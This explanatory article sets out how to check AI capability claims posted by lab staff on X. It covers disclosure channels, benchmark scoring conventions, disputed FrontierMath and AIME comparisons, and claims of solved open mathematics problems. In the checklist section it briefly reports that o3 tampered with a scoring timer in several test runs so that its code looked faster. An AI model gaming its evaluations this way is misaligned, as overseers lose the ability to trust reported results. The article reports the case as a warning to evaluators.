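# When AI lab staff announce capability findings on social media: how to check the claims, what must be reported, and what staff may say

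## Where findings about AI models are first made public

AI companies learn what their models can do by testing and using them, and some of what they learn surprises them. A capability finding is an observation that an AI model has a previously unknown ability or tendency. For example, a model may be able to find unknown security holes in working software, or may tend to give a made-up answer when the correct response is "I don't know". Customers, investors, rival companies and governments all have reasons to want such news early.

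Findings about AI models often reach the public first through an employee's post on X (formerly Twitter). An informal announcement is a public statement of a finding by staff of an AI company (a "lab", in the field's usage), normally on social media and outside any paper or official report. The field has relied on such posts for years. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, quoted a complaint that no AI lab provided user documentation and that Twitter threads had taken its place, which amounted to "documentation-by-rumor".

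### The channels and who controls them

Besides staff posts, findings about AI models may first appear in six other places. Two are the company's blog and the press, which sometimes obtains material the company did not mean to release. The third is a preprint, a research paper that its authors put online without waiting for a journal to review it. The fourth is a system card, which Google calls a "model card", where a developer describes a model's tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. The fifth is a risk report, a developer's periodic account of the dangers its models pose, which may also cover models that only its own staff use. The sixth is a regulatory filing. Companies that sell shares to the public must file disclosures with a regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

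| Channel | Who writes it | Who checks it beforehand | How fast it appears | Can it change or vanish unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff post on X | One employee | Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside | Seconds | Edits leave a history; deletion leaves nothing on X |
| Company blog | Research and publicity staff | The same company | Whenever the company chooses | Yes, unless an outsider archived the page |
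| Leak to the press | A reporter, from company material | The reporter, often with outside experts | Without warning | The company can close the source, but not recall the article |
| Preprint | The researchers | Moderators, but no peer reviewers | Hours to a few days | No, every public version stays online |
| System card | The developer | The developer, at times with outside testers | With the model, sometimes weeks late | Possibly, since the developer hosts the file |
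| Risk report | The developer's specialists | Top management, and outside reviewers in some cases | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Securities filing | The company and its lawyers | SEC staff, who do not vouch for its accuracy | Months | No, changes come as numbered amendments |

A post on X is the easiest of these to remove, but its author cannot reword it without leaving a record. According to X's *About Edit post*, paying subscribers may edit an original post up to five times within an hour, and every reader sees a label on the edited post and can open the earlier versions. (X's *Edit Posts*, a page for programmers, gives the limit as 30 minutes.) X does not allow editing of threads (chains of linked posts), so someone who finds a mistake in one has to add a correction or delete it. Deleting a post removes it from followers' timelines and search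 results, along with any reposts, according to X's *How to delete a Post*. The edit history disappears too, so anyone who means to rely on a post needs to save a copy when they first read it.

Company blogs carry more authority than employees' social media accounts, but they can be changed with less trace. OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra in a blog post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, then took the post down and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through snapshots in an internet archive. The post listed Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) on an internal OpenAI test as 4.2% in the first five snapshots, 2% in the sixth, from 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next day. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard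 mathematics test changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

Some of the changes went the other way, with two Anthropic models gaining between one and two points on a medical test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. That may well be true, since separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication, which could lead to late corrections. But two people who read the announcement three hours apart could have quoted different results in good faith. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute shifts are normal and that he would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

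A blog post can also become public before it is finished. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Among them was a draft announcement of a model named Claude Mythos, described as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune magazine made the draft public in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Two security researchers had separately found the files, and Fortune asked one of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, to assess the material. Anthropic then closed the store, blamed a human error in configuring its publishing software, and confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers. It described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". This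 confirmed that the model existed and that Anthropic thought highly of it, but the draft was still the only source for the specific comparison with other companies' models.

Preprints leave the best record. Most AI researchers post them on arXiv, a repository where an author can delete a submission only before it goes public. After that, according to the arXiv help page *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal only adds a new version stating the reason, and readers can still open the full text of the old one. Each submission also gets a date stamp, which *Submission Version Availability* recommends using to help verify who had a result first. Papers appear after some delay because arXiv announces them in batches, and *To replace an article* counts the time from Friday at 14:00 to Monday at 14:00, US Eastern time, as a single day.

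The repository does not normally require peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it, so a date stamp is not evidence that a paper is right. The one exception is for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. They face a one-year ban, and afterwards a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before the repository will post them, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported.

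System cards are tied to releases. Anthropic publishes one each time it releases a model, as it explained in its first risk report. Companies have not always published them on time. On April 2, 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that documentation for the newest Gemini model was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a model card. Earlier that year, OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. Even when a system card comes out on time, the company may have used the model internally for months before the public could read it.

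Risk reports partly fill that gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires each report to cover every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, by working against human intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such an internal model, and that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a dangerous internal model a month after Anthropic's management does, even if the company follows its policy.

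Anthropic checks its reports mostly internally. Its specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company may black out sensitive passages, but it must disclose each cut and give the complete text to at least 200 employees. Outside review is required if requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern Anthropic and have no financial stake in it. It is also required when a report covers models past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls the reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

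Securities filings are the slowest channel. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company needs before it can offer shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, nearly five months later. Public amendments followed within weeks. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended version in early November contained new text on AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17.

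SEC involvement does not guarantee that the filing is accurate. Anthropic had to state on the amendment's cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The filing is also a poor place to look for findings. Mowshowitz (2026) read the first public version closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found mostly repetitious boilerplate. The one important statement he drew from it, that the company's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, describes a strategy rather than a test result.

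### Why AI researchers gather on X

Staff choose X over other fast social networks because the people they want to reach were already there. AI researchers were an influential group on Twitter long before Elon Musk bought it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, and the purchase closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The competitors in the race that followed were therefore connected to one another from the start. In January 2026 X had 125 million daily users on mobile devices, fewer than the 141.5 million on Meta's Threads. The AI community is a small part of X's audience, but it includes many of the people able to test or refute a technical claim. Executives have followed them to X. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opened an account in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resumed posting that year after a long period of posting very little.

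People who post under their own names can get credit that a company document would spread across a whole team. The researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in a 2025 post to describe writing software by telling an AI what one wants, and the phrase caught on and remained associated with him. Staff can also use a post to warn the public without going through their employer, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in a thread about safety that drew over 100 million views.

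Employers also benefit. Tiezhen Wang, an independent analyst interviewed in the Wired article *Chinese AI Researchers Are Finding Their Voice on X* (Yang, 2026), advised the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025 to put its researchers forward on social media. He reasoned that readers would rather hear what a person has to say about a new model than read the official announcement, and he expected personal posts to bring in more feedback and perhaps collaborators. Staff at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, share job advertisements on X. Most of these benefits come as soon as a post spreads, usually before anyone has checked it.

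### Who posts now

Moonshot appears to have taken the advice. Yang quickly found about 30 accounts whose owners claimed to work there, including two cofounders, and called Moonshot arguably the most active Chinese lab on X. Executives and engineers from MiniMax and Z.ai also post there, as do several DeepSeek employees who reportedly cannot leave China because the government holds their passports. Such posting became more common in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention and Chinese researchers began to think about their reputations abroad.

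Yang's interviewees also complained about Chinese platforms. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site that once attracted experts, has turned more to fiction since 2020, and Xiaohongshu has a less technical audience. A Moonshot researcher told Yang that after the company published a paper in March 2026, users of both sites gossiped about the authors, one of whom was 17, while foreign readers on X discussed the method. This contrast is probably overdrawn. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described the team behind Moonshot's Kimi models as very active on Zhihu and took its account of how Kimi K2 works from an engineer's post there. Someone who follows only X will miss some of what Chinese labs disclose.

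Yang reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have become more reluctant to share their thinking online. Wang guessed that they now regard the design and training of their models as somewhat secret. Yang gave no count of posts to support the claim of reluctance, and it is hard to reconcile with the Coxon thread and with another Anthropic employee's post at about the same time, which put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Axios credited those two employees with setting off an entire news cycle. Perhaps staff are reluctant to describe training methods, which would help competitors, but still willing to announce that a model has done something remarkable, since they can do that without revealing the method.

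## Reading hints, anecdotes and benchmark scores

When staff announce a result without disclosing the method, readers have to judge it with much of the evidence missing. It helps to first establish what the author is claiming, because claims about AI tend to get broader as people repeat them. Someone posts that a model solved a hard problem, and the next day others write that it solves hard problems. If the model failed when someone tried again, that would count against the second claim but not the first. The table sorts common claims by what evidence would disprove them.

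| Claim | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| A model did something once | It found a security hole in a named program | The hole is not real, or a person had already found it |
| A model does something at a certain rate | It answers 25% of the questions on a test | Other testers use the same settings and get a clearly different rate |
| One model beats another | It scores higher than a rival on a mathematics exam | The order flips when both take the exam under the same conditions |
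| A tool saves time | It did a year's work in an hour | Timed comparisons on similar work show a smaller saving |
| Something big is coming | Staff are excited about an unreleased model | Nothing, unless the author names an ability and a date |

### Hints about unreleased models

In January 2025 rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-level or greater abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, complained of "lots of vague AI hype", and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on January 20 that "Twitter hype is out of control again". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), Altman added that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and asked followers to "cut your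 expectations 100x". Altman had contributed to the hype himself by posting a teasing message less than three weeks earlier, as Fortune pointed out.

Altman's denial was easier to test than the rumours because he named a period. A month later, anyone could check whether OpenAI had deployed something it called AGI, although definitions of the term vary so much that the check would have been rough. Fortune quoted a news report in which unnamed sources described OpenAI staff as "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress". That description gave readers no task or score to check, and the excitement could have come from a real advance or just from an approaching launch.

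Forecasts can also work as hints. Readers of the Anthropic employee's post that put the risk of human extinction above 10% could reasonably wonder whether the number came from tests of models they had not seen. They cannot tell from the number alone, since someone could arrive at it from published research. They would have to ask what the employee had observed.

The leaked draft about Claude Mythos was more useful, even though it was marketing copy, because it ranked a named model ahead of all others at a particular kind of work. Once outsiders have access to the model, they can test that claim and could find it false.

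### Five facts to look for

If a post does contain a testable claim, five facts largely determine how much it is worth.

- Which version of the model produced the result? Companies sometimes publish scores before a model is finished. Elon Musk's company xAI announced test results for two Grok 3 reasoning models in February 2025 while both were still in training, according to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025).
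- How did the testers bring out the ability? The field calls this elicitation: the prompts, tools, computing time and human help used to get a model to show what it can do. Much depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, found that switching the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.
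- How many problems, prompts or runs did they try? This is the attempt count, and it should include failures and anything the testers left out. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties, Epoch noted. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full test would be 66.8%.
- What did people contribute? Somebody chose the problem and wrote the prompt. They may also have supplied the key idea, or thrown away bad answers until a good one came.
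- Who checked the result, and how? METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, gave o3 a test in which it had to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that the code seemed implausibly fast, as OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card. METR counted successful cheating as zero. A tester who looked only at the scores might have announced a breakthrough.

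### Stories about saved time

Productivity anecdotes are persuasive because they usually come from people who know their own work well. On January 3, 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on the programming interface for its Gemini models, posted about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Google had been trying since the previous year to build "distributed agent orchestrators", software that coordinates many AI agents. She wrote that she had described the problem to Claude Code and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The site's summary was that the tool had reproduced in one hour a complex architecture her team had spent a full year building.

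Dogan claimed less than that. Her first post said that there were various options and that not everyone at Google agreed on them. In follow-up posts, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, she said she had been building "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas" to evaluate the tool. Her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no real details, because she could not share anything proprietary. She also called the result imperfect and was still working on it.

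These details show that the hour and the year covered different work. The team spent part of the year choosing between designs and, presumably, persuading colleagues. The hour came after that, when Dogan already knew which ideas were worth describing. The products also differ, since a toy version need not survive real use. It is still notable that a coding tool, given a short description, produced something that an expert recognised as close to her team's work. Dogan also had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor's product. She advised sceptics to try a coding agent on a subject they already know well, where they can judge the output themselves, and that is a better test than counting views.

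Taken literally, squeezing a working year of about 2,000 hours into one hour is a 2,000-fold speed-up. Measurements of whole projects give far smaller numbers, such as METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures describe different things and can both be right. If a tool speeds up a fraction *f* of a project by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

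1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If half the work is sped up a thousandfold, the whole job gets done just under twice as fast, because the other half, such as meetings, decisions and testing, takes as long as before. An engineer may therefore truthfully describe an astonishingly productive afternoon even though the team's delivery dates hardly change.

### One success out of how many tries

Suppose a model succeeds at some task in 2% of tries, and staff try it 200 times. The chance of at least one success to post about is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and they would get four successes on average. With only 35 tries, the chance of at least one would still be slightly above 50%.

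This can mislead readers even if everyone is honest. The 200 tries could come from 200 employees who each tried once, and only the few who succeeded would have anything to post, so readers would never hear about the failures.

How much a success shows about a model's ability also depends on the number of attempts. On a single try, a model that succeeds 90% of the time is 45 times as likely to succeed as the 2% model, so a post reporting a success is strong evidence of ability. With 200 tries each, the better model is practically certain to succeed at least once and the worse one has a 98% chance, so the same post is almost no evidence of which kind of model produced the success.

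This arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success. In real tests the chance varies, as Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) showed. Epoch tested GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it developed. It ran the model on the main set of 290 private problems 32 times and counted how many were solved at least once.

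| Runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Across 32 runs, GPT-5 solved fewer than half the problems because many were beyond it however often it tried. If it had had a 29% chance on every problem in every run, it would have solved practically all of them. Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it solved none.

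A success after many tries shows that the model can sometimes solve the problem, and Epoch argued that later models are then more likely to solve it reliably. This holds only when the model is very unlikely to guess the answer. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, while on a multiple-choice test, guessing would eventually find every right answer given enough tries. For a mathematical proof or a security hole, one success that someone can check establishes the result, however many attempts failed. The number of failures still matters for estimating what the next result will cost.

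### Scores decided by majority vote

Some benchmark scores build repeated tries into the scoring. For a majority-vote score, the model answers each question many times and the tester counts only its most common answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one in 60% of its tries. In 64 tries it will be right about 38 times on average, and it needs at least 33 for more than half. The chance of getting them is

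P(X ≥ 33) = Σ C(64, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(64−*k*), summed from *k* = 33 to 64,

which comes to about 93%. The model is no better at any single try than it was before. Voting cancels out its random slips, so a modest tendency to be right becomes a nearly perfect score. The effect runs the other way for a model that is right in only 40% of tries, whose majority answer is correct about 4% of the time. When questions have many possible answers, wrong ones tend to scatter, and the right answer can win with far less than half the votes.

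Charts often mark these scores with short labels. "Pass@1" is the score on one try, "cons@64" (for consensus) is the score of the majority vote over 64 tries, and "pass@64" counts a question as solved if any of the 64 answers is right. Specialists mix them up too. The newsletter Interconnects corrected its article *OpenAI's o3* (2024), which had used "pass@" for majority votes.

Voting over 64 tries also takes roughly 64 times as much computing as a single try. On ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87% with 1,024, which used about 172 times as much computing. Interconnects put the cost of the larger run at well over $1,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has also found that accuracy rises and efficiency falls steeply across the major reasoning systems as developers combine such methods.

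In February 2025, xAI and OpenAI staff argued publicly over a comparison between the two kinds of score. xAI had announced that Grok 3 (Think), the version that reasons before it answers, scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing this majority-vote score with a single-try score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high). Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, collected the figures.

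| Model | One try | Majority vote over 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Missing from xAI's comparison |

When each model gets one try, OpenAI's model scores highest and Grok 3 scores lowest. Majority voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score but fewer than 9 to Grok 3 mini's, and that difference was enough to reverse their order. Readers therefore cannot calculate a single-try score by subtracting a fixed amount from a majority-vote score.

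Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY. He had a point about the method, because OpenAI's charts for its earlier o1 model had shown majority-vote scores as shaded extensions to the bars, a detail that Interconnects thought readers commonly missed. But OpenAI had used those scores for a different comparison, as Data Phoenix noted. It gave the older o1 the benefit of voting to show that o3-mini could beat it with a single try, whereas xAI gave that benefit to its own model.

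xAI did not hide what it had done, since its launch post labelled the 93.3% as "cons@64" and called it the company's highest level of computing. The trouble was with the comparison. It was also hard to put in context, because xAI had published no model card and only a handful of benchmarks, which *Go Grok Yourself*, a review from launch week, took as a sign that the company had selected them. Choosing which tests to report is the 200-tries problem again, with benchmarks in place of attempts.

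OpenAI set a better example two months later by stating the test conditions with its scores. It reported that o4-mini, when allowed to run Python code, scored 99.5% on the same exam with one try and 100% when it gave the consensus of eight tries. It also warned against comparing these scores with those of models without such tools. A sentence stating the test conditions would have prevented most of the two companies' argument over Grok 3.

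### OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 and announced that the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, where the best earlier result was 2%. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation on each question.

The number impressed people well placed to interpret it. In the personal essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office recalls being "really freaked out" by the number. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician and the main developer of the test, said the next day that he was shocked too. He expected o3 to win gold easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

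Epoch published its own results for the released o3 on April 18, 2025, with a score of about 10%. OpenAI's higher figure had made the news, but the company's published results had also included a lower one that matched Epoch's (Gülen, 2025).

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in December, and that the set of problems had also changed. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger scaffold or more computing time than Epoch did. Outsiders could not tell how much each of these contributed.

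Epoch's result refuted what many readers had inferred from the December figure, that customers would soon have a model that could answer a quarter of the questions. It did not show that the figure itself was false, because Epoch had not repeated OpenAI's test under the same conditions. Customers had to wait a few months longer for such a model, and by October 2025 GPT-5 was scoring 29% in a single run on Epoch's own scaffold.

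The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark became public only with the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the relationship, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it.

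A reader in December 2024 would have wanted to know that OpenAI, which announced the record, had paid for the test and had most of the answers, even though having them is not evidence that it trained o3 on them. The fifth question on the checklist, who checked the result, should therefore also cover who paid for the test and who could see its answers.

### Launch scores and independent tests in 2026

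Scores that companies publish at launch are still hard to compare. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week at the start of September 2026. Judging by the published benchmarks alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. It scored ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) rejected that conclusion in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, arguing that the companies had released so little about their scaffolds, prompts, tools and sampling that the scores might well not be comparable.

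Epoch's scaffold experiments suggest that if two companies each test their own model in their own scaffold, a ten-point gap could come from the software around the models. Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for finding out the most that AI can currently do, but a launch chart can easily mix results from both.

Independent testers such as Epoch AI avoid part of the problem by testing every model with the same settings. Epoch AI also documents those settings. On FrontierMath, a model may run Python code and submit one answer per problem. It has a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and must answer once it has used 660,000, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Anyone who quotes a score from this test can therefore say how Epoch AI obtained it.

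The problems themselves proved less reliable. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of them and assumed 10% to be safe. On June 12, 2026, it released a new version after finding errors in 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores from before that date, including both o3 scores, are based on the uncorrected version and are not directly comparable with newer ones. Some of the problems that GPT-5 never solved may have had incorrect reference answers. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the test.

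Outside testers make other mistakes. Epoch meant to set GPT-5 to "high" reasoning effort for its 32-run experiment, but a bug in its software left the setting at "medium". Epoch disclosed the error in the article and judged that the conclusions would stand. Many testers also depend on other companies to host the models they test. Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and that hosts did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with established ones. A low independent score in the first days after a launch may therefore reflect a fault at the host.

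Developers' own numbers have been more reliable on simpler tests. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and needs no elaborate scaffold. Epoch found that developers' reported scores on it match those from independent runs. Epoch's own scores for one model ranged from 74% to 80% as it varied the prompt and the randomness setting, and they varied about as much when it repeated the test with the same settings. If a post announces a two-point lead on a test of this size, that lead could disappear on the next run.

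## Checking a claim that a model solved an open problem

Benchmarks such as FrontierMath come with reference answers, even if some turn out to be wrong. An open problem, one that mathematicians have not settled, comes with none. When staff post that a model has solved one, readers need to answer five questions, preferably in this order:

1. Was the problem still open?
2. Is the answer correct?
3. Did the model prove the famous statement, or something that sounds like it?
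4. How much did people contribute?
5. How many problems did the company try?

The search for earlier solutions comes first because it may take only an afternoon and could save specialists months of checking a long proof of a result that was already published. Human help and failed attempts come last because they don't affect whether a theorem is true.

### Was the problem open?

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, scattered over so many documents that people have wasted time on ones that others had already solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as "open". That label means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem.

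On October 12, 2025, Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5-pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had just "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions to a total of ten problems "listed as open", and reported "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then shared the news. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes all three posts, so readers can see where the meaning changed.

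| Author | Key words | What a reader would understand |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck | "solved", in quotation marks, and "solved 20 years ago" | Somebody else solved the problem and GPT-5 found the paper |
| Sellke | "listed as open" | A website has the problems down as open |
| Weil | "found solutions" and "previously unsolved" | Nobody had solved the problems until GPT-5 did |

The word "found" made the mistake easy because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck also used the phrase "found solutions", although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. But the words "previously unsolved" made the claim false. Sellke had written "listed as", which limited his statement to Bloom's records, while Weil's version said that no one had solved the problems. Weil added that they had all "been open for decades", which ruled out the innocent reading.

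Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had only found references that he did not know about. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes his answer at length. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*, Weil deleted his post and said that he had misunderstood Sellke's. Colleagues who had amplified the claim apologised. Weil's explanation is plausible, because someone who does not know how Bloom uses "open" could easily read Sellke's post that way, but a message to Bloom would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

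A month later, OpenAI's paper *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described the results accurately. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who wrote that section, reported "previously published solutions to 10 problems not previously marked as known". They also listed ten problems, rather than eleven, for which they had found partial progress in the existing literature. Finding this work helps mathematicians, and Bloom had called GPT-5's searching "useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration.

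The same confusion can arise when a model does write its own proof. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle translated them into a language that a computer can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer check can't detect this, because it only tests whether a proof is correct. Other problems in the batch were open but minor, and were solved with known methods.

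Google DeepMind tried Aletheia, its research agent built on the Gemini model, on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. AI screened the answers, and human experts then evaluated them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, summarises the outcome.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently new solution, found without human help | 5 | 0.7% |
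| Solution already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| Neither | 687 | 98.1% |

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts the number of open problems solved at four instead of five. On either count, most of the 13 "open" problems that the study resolved already had a published solution. Someone who saw a post in early 2026 about an AI solution to a little-known Erdős problem should therefore have expected, before checking, that an earlier solution probably existed.

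Models have improved since then, so the 0.7% is too low as a forecast for a current model. The share of solutions that turn out to be old also depends on how much attention a problem has had. A paper may well have answered an obscure conjecture from a 1960s conference without anyone connecting the two. This is very unlikely for a problem that specialists have worked on for decades, such as the Jacobian conjecture discussed below.

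A reader can start with the problem's page on Bloom's site, which has a discussion thread, and see who says the problem is open and on what grounds. The reader can then search the literature, and an AI model is a good tool for this, as Bubeck said. Bloom has already done this work for the 68 problems he chose for the benchmark that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced. All of them are significant and were open as of August 2026.

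### Is the answer correct?

How long this check takes depends mostly on the form of the answer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced two results on X five weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Strangers could confirm one overnight, while experts spent weeks checking the other.

The first concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to calculate a new point from a given point's coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes the space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes the space near any point. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, says that another polynomial map must then send every point back to where it came from.

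A single map can refute this. It needs a constant, nonzero determinant, and it has to send two different points to the same place, since no map could then tell which of the two to send back. Alpöge wrote on the night of the World Cup final, July 19, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false", and gave a map that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduced the post. The formula takes up fewer than 100 characters. It turns the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a point with these three coordinates:

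*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that the map merges points. Take (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains *x* or *y* vanishes, which leaves *P* = −1/4, *Q* = 0 and *R* = 0. Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and

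*P* = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*Q* = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*R* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Both points land on (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map therefore has no inverse.

To check the determinant, a reader first makes a three-by-three table of how fast each of *P*, *Q* and *R* changes as *x*, *y* or *z* changes, then calculates the determinant of that table. At the point (0, 0, 0), the rows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. At a general point the entries are long polynomials, but after multiplying out, all the terms with *x*, *y* or *z* cancel, leaving −2. This takes a tedious page of algebra by hand, but free algebra software does it almost instantly.

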